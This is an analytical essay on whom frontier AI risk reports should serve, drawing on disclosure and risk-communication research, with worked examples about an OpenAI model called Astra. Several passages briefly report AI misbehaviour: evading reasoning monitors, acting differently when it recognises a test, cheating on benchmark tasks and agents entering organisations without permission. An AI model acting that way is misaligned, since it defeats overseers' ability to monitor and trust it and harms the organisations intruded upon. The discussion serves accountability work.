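People endangered by a company's activity do not always get a document written for them. The table compares the readers in the six cases.

| Document or notice | Reader addressed | Reader's stake | What the reader can do | Who reads on the reader's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's solvency report | Policyholders and beneficiaries; market professionals | Mostly contractual or financial | Switch insurer, complain to the supervisor | Rating agencies, brokers, supervisors |
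| Chemical plant notice | Everyone an accident is likely to affect | Exposure without contract | Take shelter, ask for the safety report, go to the council | Inspectors, local authorities, campaign groups |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Possible investors | Financial | Decline to buy, sell, sue over a false statement | Analysts, SEC staff, journalists |
| Developers' risk reports and system cards | The public in name, specialists in practice | All three kinds | Customers can switch; others can press for rules | METR, researchers, journalists |
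| Reports under California and EU law | The public and a state office in California; mainly the AI Office in the EU | Exposure without contract | Complain to officials, vote | California's attorney general, the AI Office |
| Notices after the 2026 incidents | Organisations whose systems an agent entered | Mostly exposure without contract | Fix the weakness, replace passwords, check records | Services that hold other people's accounts or data |

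Risk reports generally serve readers with a contract or shares best. These readers get a document about a decision they have to make, they can usually take their money elsewhere, and professionals are paid to read for them. People who are exposed to the risk but have no contract tend to get a document written for the general public, or a summary of a document that an authority has seen in full.

The chemical plant notice is an exception, because neighbours have no contract but receive instructions they can follow. So is a notice about an AI agent's intrusion, if it arrives in time. The sender of either notice can list its recipients. The injured cyclist is the opposite exception, because she counts as a reader of the solvency report under EU law but can do very little with it.

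Disclosure policies outside AI often leave their audience vague too. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied 15 American disclosure policies and found that most define their users simply as "the public", so the actual users are whoever takes an interest. A definition this broad lets a policy adapt when new users appear, but it may also keep lawmakers from checking that different groups can use the information. The people who take an interest in a 186-page Risk Report will mostly be specialists.

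### The argument for readers without a contract

The case for a wider audience has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A risk report should serve the people who bear the risk.
2. The gravest risks of frontier AI fall largely on people who have no contract with the developer.
3. Those people can rarely avoid the risk or bargain over it one by one.
4. A risk report should therefore also serve those who can act for them.

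Existing law supports the idea that a report should serve the people who bear the risk. Solvency reports, prospectuses and chemical plant notices are meant for the people who would suffer the losses they describe. A developer's risk report concerns catastrophes, so by the same logic it should serve the people a catastrophe would harm.

But policyholders can benefit from a solvency report they never read, so the premise requires only that a report help the people at risk, even if it is written for other readers.

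The premise about contracts needs qualifying, because many of the people at risk are also users or own shares through a pension fund. Suppose a woman has $50,000 in a fund that holds 1% of its assets in an AI developer, which gives her a $500 stake. If attackers use the developer's model against her hospital and the delay to her operation costs her $40,000 in wages, she loses 80 times her stake. Selling the shares or cancelling a subscription beforehand would not have made the hospital any safer, because the attackers would still have had the model.

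The gravest risks reach people, even those who use Claude every day, in ways that no contract with the developer covers. "Exposure without contract" therefore describes a person's relation to a particular risk. A hospital can be a customer where the quality of a model's answers is concerned, but an outsider if it is attacked.

### Who can protect themselves

The premise that people can rarely avoid the risk is least true of organisations with technical staff, such as hospitals and network operators, because they can act on a security warning. Other institutions could prepare for slower changes. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that if developers published the expected dates of a training run, schools, universities, job centres and retraining providers could prepare for the new model.

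Patients and account holders depend on such organisations. A patient cannot update her hospital's software, so a report may help her most if the hospital's IT department reads it. It won't help her if the hospital has no competent staff or takes a day and a half to open the message, as the Australian agency did with OpenAI's email.

People worried about an engineered disease can take few precautions, so they have to act politically. Their power to do so depends on where they live. Californians can vote for the legislators who regulate most of the leading American developers, but an Australian patient cannot, even though an American company's agent reached her country's health insurance portal.

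The Seoul commitments do little to correct this. They allow companies to withhold some information from the public but ask them to share more detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". OpenAI's home government is the United States, so Australia would depend on it to pass on a warning. Belfield's proposals for sharing information before training also give home governments as the main example of a trusted reader. A foreign government has some leverage over a developer that wants to sell in its market, which is why the EU can impose obligations on American companies, but a small country has less.

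Future people cannot vote or read risk reports today, but a catastrophe could still determine how they live or whether they exist. Only representatives chosen by someone else can read the reports on their behalf. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner to represent people not yet born, but the commissioner oversees Welsh public bodies and has no authority over AI companies.

Bargaining individually fails for almost everyone except large customers. Suppose a safeguard would be worth $3 a year to each of ten million people, or $30 million a year in total. Reading the August Risk Report takes almost six hours. If people value their time at $15 an hour, reading it costs each person almost $90, so nobody has a financial reason to do it. If one organisation hired a specialist for $150,000 to read the reports and argue for the safeguard, the cost would be 1.5 cents per person. This is a strong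 reason to write for intermediaries, but it's unclear who would pay the specialist, because each person would benefit whether or not they contributed.

### From a published fact to a change in conduct

Publishing a report is not enough to serve people. Fung, Graham and Weil say disclosure works through an "action cycle" in which a company publishes information, users understand it and change what they do, and the company notices and responds. In their view, a disclosure policy succeeds only if the company's response advances the policy's aim.

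Users can change their behaviour without advancing that aim. Nutrition labels might lead shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would leave their hearts no healthier. Similarly, customers who left Anthropic over its missing biological filters might not improve safety if they switched to a developer whose gaps are unknown.

Fung, Graham and Weil found that people use information when it helps them achieve a goal, when it fits how they already make decisions, and when they can understand it. For example, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window since 1998, so diners see it when they choose where to eat. Early research found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

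The American government's five-colour terrorism alert, by contrast, failed although it was just as simple. People could not picture the threat behind "orange", and the official advice was vague, such as to stay tuned to the television or radio. A patient has the same difficulties with Anthropic's rating of "low". She doesn't know what kind of event the company has in mind, and she would do nothing differently if the rating were "very low".

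Even people with a lot at stake may be unable to use a comparison. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) discusses a 1999 estimate that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Yet surveys suggested that most patients ignored hospital report cards and relied on their doctors and families instead. Many also had little choice of hospital, because they needed care unexpectedly or their insurance limited where they could go.

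By these standards, a hospital's IT department is a much better audience for AI disclosures than its patients are. The department already deals with security warnings, so it can handle news that a model can break into a particular records system in the same way. For risks that no organisation can fix by itself, the closest successful example is probably mortgage disclosure. Since 1975, American banks have had to disclose where they lend and, after later changes, to whom. As Fung, Graham and Weil explain, these figures are of little use to a person applying for a mortgage. But community groups and economists read them on behalf of people who would not have, and used them to document racial discrimination. The groups then negotiated with banks for better lending. They had leverage partly because regulators consider a bank's record of serving its local communities before approving a merger.

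Companies may also change before readers respond. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) mentions chemical companies that reduced their toxic pollution before the public and the press had responded to the figures. One explanation for the improvement among American water suppliers is similar. The possibility of early change gives developers a reason to publish even if few people read the report, but a company will act early only if it expects somebody to respond.

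Weil and colleagues also warn that disclosure may be the wrong tool for a government when experts disagree on how to measure the risk, when nobody can communicate it clearly, or when agencies lack the capacity to oversee the disclosure system. They suggest, for example, that a government might do better to ban mercury in food than to label it. Frontier AI fits the first condition and probably the second. This is a serious objection to relying on public reports to make AI safe, but a weaker one to writing the reports, since a regulator that sets standards needs evidence too. If anything, the objection strengthens the case for including regulators in the audience.

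### Readers who can question and punish

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a specific person or body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A published risk report can give a forum information, but the developer is accountable in this sense only if a forum examines the report.

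Bovens was writing about public bodies in the EU, but his test also works for companies. The table applies it to some readers of AI risk reports.

| Reader | Can get answers from the developer | Can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Only if the developer chooses to reply | A vote, or a lawsuit after harm |
| Journalist | Only if the developer chooses to reply | Bad publicity |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic | Yes, under an agreement | Bad publicity |
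| California's attorney general | Yes, through legal proceedings | A lawsuit for up to $1 million per violation |
| European Commission | Yes | Recall of a model |

All of them can pass judgement, but "the public" as a whole cannot do even that, because it has no way to meet, ask a question or agree on a verdict. A report addressed only to the public therefore has no forum unless somebody acts as one.

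The forum itself does not have to punish the actor. Bovens points out that many audit offices can expose waste but depend on parliament to act on their findings. AI evaluators could work the same way. METR can ask Anthropic detailed questions but cannot fine it. California's attorney general can seek a penalty, and METR's published reviews could help the attorney general notice a broken commitment that might otherwise be missed. A redaction that seems minor to an ordinary reader could prevent this, for example by removing the finding that would have justified an investigation.

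Bovens also gives an example that favours publishing reports for people with little power. In the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, inspectors' reports on individual schools are published online. He found little evidence that parents left schools or complained because of them, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. The analogy is limited because independent inspectors write the school reports, while AI developers mostly write their own. Still, the example suggests that a public report can affect the people who run an organisation even when its readers do almost nothing.

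### Who pays the readers

Policyholders' intermediaries have steady reasons to read insurers' reports. The law requires supervisors to monitor insurers and requires auditors to check their balance sheets. Brokers earn commissions, and rating agencies earn fees, often from the insurers they rate. These fees create a conflict of interest, but they also ensure that somebody examines an insurer even in uneventful years.

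The people exposed to AI have fewer such readers. Officials in Brussels and California read some developers' reports as part of their job. Outside government, nonprofits, academics and journalists do much of the reading. A nonprofit needs donors, an academic may prefer a question that leads to a publication, and a newspaper may stop covering a story once it is old. None of them has to read the next report. An evaluator such as METR also depends on the developer's cooperation.

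Intermediaries may also want something different from the people they are supposed to help. Weil and colleagues warn of this for risks such as pollution, which require a collective response. Another example is the financial reports of American unions, which were intended for union members. For decades few members used them, and before 2000 they had to visit a government reading room or order copies by post. When the government demanded much more detail in 2003, the main support came from non-union business interests, and some people suspected that the purpose was to weaken unions. A rival AI company or a group opposed to all AI development could likewise read a risk report carefully without representing patients well. Several intermediaries with different aims would reduce this problem.

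The lack of organised readers also affects whether disclosure rules last. A disclosure rule imposes noticeable costs on a few companies and gives small benefits to many people, so the companies have a stronger incentive to lobby. Fung, Graham and Weil found that rules are most likely to improve over time when organised users support them and some of the disclosing companies benefit too. A few AI companies might benefit, since a developer that already publishes a lot may want its rivals to do the same. Organised users are scarcer, but hospital associations, unions and liability insurers could fill that role because they have staff and members who could lose money or patients. Naming them as intended readers would give them a reason to ask for better reports.

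### A right to be told

The argument so far has been based on what somebody can do with the information. On a rival view, developers owe people information because they put those people at risk, whether or not the people can use it. American "right-to-know" laws partly reflect this idea. Fung and colleagues recount how unions' demands for information about workplace hazards and citizens' groups' demands for information about toxic chemicals led to local laws.

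The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a basis for the view in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others, which can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. An absolute right would rule out driving, for example, because drivers endanger one another, but most people also benefit from the roads.

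Hansson's criterion is about when a risk is acceptable, but it also supports a right to be told about the risk. An AI developer might claim that a patient gains more from better medicines than she loses from the danger of an attack. She cannot dispute that claim if she doesn't know about the danger. On this view, people abroad have as strong a right to the information as Californians do, because the right depends on their exposure to the risk, not their influence over the developer.

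The obvious reply is that giving people information they can't use does not fulfil a duty to inform them. Since 1983, American employers have had to provide data sheets on hazardous chemicals at work. Fung, Graham and Weil cite a study in which workers could understand only about 60% of the contents. An employer who posts the sheet may have complied with the law, but the workers still don't know everything they need to. Putting a long Risk Report online has the same weakness.

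The reply is convincing if "unusable" means that people cannot understand the information, but not if it means that they understand it and cannot act on it. A doctor who discovers an untreatable illness should normally explain it to the patient, not just hand over the laboratory results. A developer similarly owes people an explanation they can follow, even of a danger they cannot avoid.

The right to be told therefore adds readers whom a purely practical test would leave out. These readers are not entitled to every detail, since publishing instructions for an attack would put the same people at new risk. Telling people about a danger is also not the same as getting their consent. If Hansson is right, the developer would still have to show that the arrangement was fair to them and worked to their advantage.

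### What Americans said they wanted

Most risk management standards include continuing communication and consultation. Ziosi and colleagues left this out of their survey of open problems in frontier AI to keep the scope manageable. There has been at least one sizeable attempt to consult the public about AI risks. For *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project, which tries to connect public opinion to decisions about AI, asked 1,000 Americans to compare pairs of statements about making AI safe for the public. The sample matched the census on gender, age, income and region.

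Participants had written 44 of the 136 statements. The highest-scoring statement, with 67 points based on its wins and losses, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work. Its author was worried about overreliance on something people did not understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second, with 66. When the researchers grouped the statements, oversight, understanding and governance all ranked above every specific type of risk, and worries about too much regulation ranked last.

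These answers suggest that people want to understand AI and have somebody supervise it, which fits both the right to be told and the case for intermediaries. But the survey did not cover what a developer should put in a risk report. Overreliance is mainly a user's concern. Six participants later met OpenAI and asked for more accessible information about how AI systems work, to help them make informed decisions. Someone whose hospital had been attacked would probably ask different questions. Two statements closer to that person's interests, about assessing the risks and harms of AI after its release, ranked 22nd and 33rd.

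The organisers also removed statements that they could not act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This made the results easier for a company to use but excluded people who might want a risk report mainly as evidence for stopping the technology. The survey took place in June 2023, three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so opinions may have changed since.

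OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the findings and respond. In Bovens's terms this was consultation, because the participants could not impose consequences if they disliked the response. A developer that wanted to know what the groups affected by its AI need would also have to ask them separately, because a representative sample of Americans contains few hospital IT managers and nobody living abroad.

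## Format and level of detail for readers with no contract

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* limits the part of an insurer's solvency report written for customers to information likely to matter to an average policyholder's decisions. AI developers could likewise limit what they publish for lay readers to what bears on an average reader's decisions.

### The average-reader test on a real summary

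OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is a convenient document to try this on. OpenAI published it on 3 September with a new model, GPT-6 Astra. The overview covers seven points in fewer than 1,000 words.

If the average reader is deciding whether to use Astra, the test would keep the points on everyday use: Astra is better than its predecessor at resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages, less likely to lose data or make unauthorised payments, and more consistent in applying age limits to users under 18. The test would probably remove the two findings that matter most to people who never use Astra. The first is that Astra can discover unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which would hardly change a parent's choice of homework helper. The second is that Astra, when instructed to misbehave, could sometimes evade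 the monitors that check its reasoning.

If the average reader is someone without an account, the test leaves even less in the report, because that person isn't deciding whether to buy anything. They may vote, but few people change their vote over one fact about one AI model, so a test based on the average voter would still remove nearly everything.

A fact can have a high average benefit per reader even if it doesn't affect a typical reader's decisions. Suppose 10,000 people read that a model can break into a certain database, and one of them runs a hospital's computers. She installs an update and prevents $5 million of damage, which averages $500 per reader, although the fact is useless to the other 9,999. Writing for a typical reader is less of a problem for insurers, because most policyholders face the same few choices.

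### Judging the risk and knowing who is answerable

A disclosure rule for people without a contract could be based on the judgements they need to make instead of on purchases. Developers would publish the information a person needs to judge whether the risk is acceptable and who is answerable for it, along with the information that person's representatives need to check the developer's claims.

This rule keeps both findings that the insurance test removed, but it excludes a good deal else. Five of the overview's seven points are comparisons with earlier models, and readers can't judge from an improvement whether the current level is acceptable. For example, OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The number of flags might have fallen from 10 to 5 or from 5,400 to 2,700. A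 citizen would need the count, and a researcher would need to know what triggered a flag.

Responsibility is easier to describe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long document behind the overview, explains that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The public therefore knows who made the decision inside OpenAI. Under the new rule, OpenAI would also name the authorities that could act if the decision was wrong, such as California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office, and explain how to contact them.

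One weakness of the rule is that people disagree about what is acceptable, so a determined reader could claim to need everything. A fixed list of questions would help: who could be harmed, how badly, how likely it is, how sure the developer is, what would change its judgement, and who made the decision. Somebody other than the developer should write the list. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues draw this lesson in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* from the transparency reports of social media companies, which are meant for investors, advertisers, users and affected non-users alike. Those companies mostly chose what to report, so they could include only what made them look good.

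Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on what people get in return, so a developer would have to describe the benefits to non-users, which could tempt it to advertise. Limiting this description to one or two sentences, with the evidence in a longer document, would reduce that temptation.

### A report in three layers

The rule covers two kinds of reader, the person at risk and the people who check claims for that person, and they need different documents. An organisation that a developer can identify also needs its own message.

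| | Short statement | Technical part | Direct notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Anyone at risk, and journalists | Researchers, regulators, insurers, hospital associations | Organisations and people the developer can identify |
| Contents | Answers to the fixed questions | Evidence, assumptions, test conditions, dissenting views, a list of redactions | What happened or could happen to the recipient, what to do, whom to call |
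| Length | Two pages | As long as the evidence requires, with numbered claims | One page |
| Timing | Before release, and whenever the judgement changes | At release, with a public log of changes | Immediately if an intruder may still have access, otherwise within days |
| Channel | The developer's website, regulators' websites and the press, in several languages | One permanent web address, with data that others can download | The recipient's security staff, by phone as well as email, or the service that holds the person's account |

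Two pages hold about 900 words and take less than four minutes to read. OpenAI's overview is about that short, but few lay readers would understand "checkpoint encryption" or "Pareto improvement". A developer that wants the public to understand its statement has to test the draft on people outside the industry.

The short statement cannot replace the technical part. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called the fairly brief system card for an earlier OpenAI model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones, and was not confident that the tests would have detected new alignment problems or dangerous abilities. Even a reader as experienced as thezvi can do little for the public if the report provides too little evidence.

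Developers can warn people before a release. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It released Astra 27 days later. A hospital that needs two weeks to test and install an update would have had enough time, if it knew what to update.

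Direct notices can supply that missing information. Bruce (2026), in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, reports that the flaw exposed sensitive data and that hospitals around the world use the software, but does not name the vendor. Keeping the name secret until there is a fix protects patients, but a security officer who reads the news can't tell whether her hospital is affected. Google presumably has no list of the hospitals that use the product, but the vendor does, so the AI developer should notify the vendor at once and the vendor should notify its customers. These notices should arrive without anyone having to ask, like the safety notices that European chemical plants send out.

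Trade bodies can help with more general warnings. The Coalition for Health AI has set up a group on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models and plans to write playbooks for defending against them (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*). A small hospital is more likely to follow a playbook than to study a system card.

People often object to publishing more because detail helps attackers. OpenAI withheld the configurations, the methods and the names of the products that Astra broke into, because some systems might still have the flaws. That reason weakens once users have installed a fix. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could give some sensitive facts about their internal models to auditors and regulators first and publish them after a short delay. The same approach would work for security flaws if every redaction had a review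 date.

Some details may never be safe to publish. OpenAI tests its biological safeguards against three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and shares the scenarios only with selected third parties. In such cases the public has to rely on an outside reviewer's verdict. The short statement rarely needs dangerous detail. For example, a citizen can understand that Astra broke into a current browser without being told how it did so.

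### Keeping the layers in agreement

Writing three versions takes effort, but the bigger problem is that they may conflict. Measurement is expensive, as Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues point out for social media companies, but all three versions can use the same measurements.

A conflict between a summary and the full document is more serious, because someone who reads only a two-page summary can't notice it. In June, Anthropic had to correct a summary whose risk rating differed from the system card's. OpenAI's documents on Astra also differ in places. The system card opens with the same seven points as the overview, but OpenAI later added a sentence to the card's point on alignment that refers readers to the limits of its tests, including that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The overview had no such sentence when OpenAI published it on 3 September.

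The accounts of how Astra broke into a browser also differ. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, describes the target as a hardened browser, meaning one with strong protections. The system card adds that Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the usual security protections, and then needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Leaving this out of a short statement would be harmless, because Astra did break into the official release. If it had failed to, the same omission would have misled readers.

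The overview's many flattering comparisons give some support to critics who worry about spin in plain summaries, but if the developer doesn't publish a summary, somebody else will write one. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) condensed another outlet's article on the 186-page Risk Report. It called the risk that Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low" one of the "smaller hazards". In Anthropic's report, that risk is misalignment in high-stakes settings, and several of the claims under it concern catastrophic harm. SC Media had no obvious reason to play the risk down, so this was probably an honest mistake.

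An official statement is therefore still worth having, provided that someone independent checks it. An auditor with access to the unredacted evidence could take four steps:

1. Trace every numbered claim in the short statement to its evidence in the technical part, and check that the wording is no stronger than the evidence.
2. Work in the opposite direction by taking serious findings from the technical part and checking whether the short statement reflects them.
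3. Give the short statement to lay readers and the technical part to specialists, and ask both groups how likely and how bad the harm is.
4. Repeat the comparison whenever the developer changes either document.

Working backwards matters most for detecting spin, because a misleading summary can consist entirely of true sentences. Suppose the technical part contains 40 serious findings, and the short statement contradicts or wrongly omits four of them. An auditor who checks ten findings at random has a 70% chance of catching at least one of the four, and one who checks 20 has a 95% chance. With only 40 findings, the auditor might as well check them all.

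The test with readers can reveal problems that the other steps miss. If lay readers put the chance of a disaster at one in 1,000 and specialists put it at one in 50, the statement has failed even if every sentence in it is accurate.

Outsiders can make published reports easier to compare without access to confidential evidence. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns developers' system cards into trading cards so that people can compare models and find gaps, though only in what the companies have published.

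### How people understand words and numbers for risk

Developers often describe the chance of a catastrophe in words. Anthropic, for example, again rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Experiments in medicine and climate science suggest that readers will interpret such a word very differently from its author.

Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients about the Side Effects of Medicines*, asked 120 patients taking statins to estimate the likelihood of side effects. Some were told that constipation was "common", and their average estimate was 34.2%. Others were told that it affected 2.5% of people, and their average estimate was 8.1%. For pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation, the average estimate was 18% among patients told it was "rare" and 2.1% among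 those told it affected 0.04% of people. Patients given the number still overestimated the risk of pancreatitis about fiftyfold, but those given only the word overestimated it 450-fold. A developer might therefore frighten people more by describing a risk as "low" than by publishing a small number.

Readers may misunderstand probability words even if the report defines them elsewhere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a chance of more than 90%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood the IPCC's statements. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each phrase, readers' interpretations were closer to the official definitions. A short statement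 about AI should also print the range every time it uses a word such as "unlikely".

The way a probability is written also affects how readers judge the risk. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused, compared with 41% of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence. The two descriptions are equivalent, but the second probably made it easier to picture a violent patient. A developer could make some risks seem larger and others smaller by choosing a different format for each, so a report should use the same format throughout.

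Frequencies are also harder to interpret for frontier AI than for patients, because OpenAI's release of Astra can't be compared with many similar cases the way a patient can. "One in 1,000 a year" therefore expresses how likely the developer believes the harm to be, and the short statement should make this clear.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports that stating uncertainty reduced people's trust in numbers and their source only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of a numerical range. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, a total of 5,780 people read facts on topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Participants did notice the uncertainty. The finding is relevant to developers, who may fear that admitting uncertainty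 will make readers trust them less.

That is encouraging, though the ranges for AI could be far wider. Nobody knows how people would react if a developer put the chance of a disaster somewhere between one in 100 and one in 100,000, and it would be reasonable for them to trust such an estimate less.

### One finding for four readers

OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability is a good test of the format. In a lab, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it any ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. This took 12 hours for the operating system and 41 hours in total for the browser's official release.

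OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in its policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

The table shows this finding rewritten for four readers, as if OpenAI were addressing them. The letters stand for figures that OpenAI would have to supply and that would differ for each reader.

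| Reader | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Investor | If attackers misuse Astra, we could owe victims up to D dollars and lose customers; we put the chance at X in 1,000 over the next year, think the true figure is between L and H, and would raise it if someone found a reusable way past our safeguards. |
| Customer | If Astra exploits a weakness in your systems without your permission, you could lose data or D days of work; we expect this in X of every million tasks, think the true figure is between L and H, and would revise it if our monitors caught more attempts. |
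| Hospital's security officer | An attacker using Astra could enter through an unknown flaw in products P and shut down systems that your patients need for D days; we put the chance for a hospital like yours at X in 1,000 a year, think the true figure is between L and H, and would lower it once you had installed the fixes. |
| Citizen | Astra can break into some widely used software by itself, and if our safeguards fail, an attack could injure D people who have never used it; we put the chance at X in 10,000 over the next year, think the true figure is between L and H, and would withdraw Astra if it rose above W. |

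All four sentences are based on the same tests, but they give different harms and probabilities because each reader could suffer a different event. For example, the citizen's figure includes attacks that nobody could trace to OpenAI, which the investor's figure excludes. An auditor would have to check that the figures differ because the events do, and not because of a wish to please the reader.

OpenAI's account of the finding contains only part of what the sentences need.

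| Element | What OpenAI reports | What is missing from the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be harmed | Scenarios involving widely used systems, critical infrastructure and international finance | The affected products, and what would happen to hospitals and patients |
| How badly | "Multibillion-dollar consequences" in the financial scenario | The number of people an attack could injure |
| How likely | Success rates in tests | The yearly chance of a real attack with the safeguards switched on |
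| How sure | The company believes Astra meets the threshold, and its tests may understate what the model can do | A range for the chance of harm |
| What would change the judgement | Better tools or longer tests could reveal more ability | The result that would lead OpenAI to restrict or withdraw Astra |

The missing probability of severe harm is the most serious gap for the citizen. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI states that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which could describe a chance of one in 100 or one in a million. The company also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915²⁰) of succeeding at least once, even though most attempts would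 fail. OpenAI has other defences, such as classifiers, so the real chance should be lower, but readers can't tell how much lower without knowing how often those defences fail.

The citizen should also hear about an outside test that points to a limit on Astra's ability. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This may be compatible with OpenAI's own results, because the companies might define "hardened" differently and OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents. The technical part should explain the difference, and the short statement should give it at least a clause, since it affects how sure anyone can be of Astra's ability.

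Insurers can report a solvency ratio because the law defines how to calculate it. AI has no comparable number, so a developer could object that the letters require precision nobody has. Publishing a range would be more honest than inventing a precise figure. If the developer cannot defend even a range, it should say that it does not know how likely the harm is and released the model anyway, which would be valuable information for a citizen.

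Independent tests are unlikely to produce a single number soon. Gray Swan (2026), a company that also tests models privately for AI developers, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks in December. The company pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of cheating on tasks, at 62.8%, and malicious instructions succeeded most often against a model from Nvidia, at 94.3%.

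Averaging test results could hide the one a reader needs. A model that failed 2% of one test and 60% of another would have the same average as one that failed 31% of both. A hospital whose AI system reads emails from strangers would care mainly about how well the system resists malicious instructions.

Simple counts may be more useful to outsiders than an overall score. Under EU rules for large online platforms, the social media company X had to report how many of its content moderators spoke each language. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues note that X had more than 2,000 for English but at most two for each of several other languages, including Dutch, Italian and Polish. A Polish user could see at once that something was wrong, even though these counts did not measure the platform's overall safety.

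AI developers could likewise publish how many outside organisations their agents had entered without permission and how many days the developer took to notify each one. People could compare these figures across companies even while experts disagreed about the chance of a catastrophe. A developer that searched its old tests thoroughly would find more intrusions than one that barely looked, so each developer should publish the number of tests it reviewed beside the number of intrusions.
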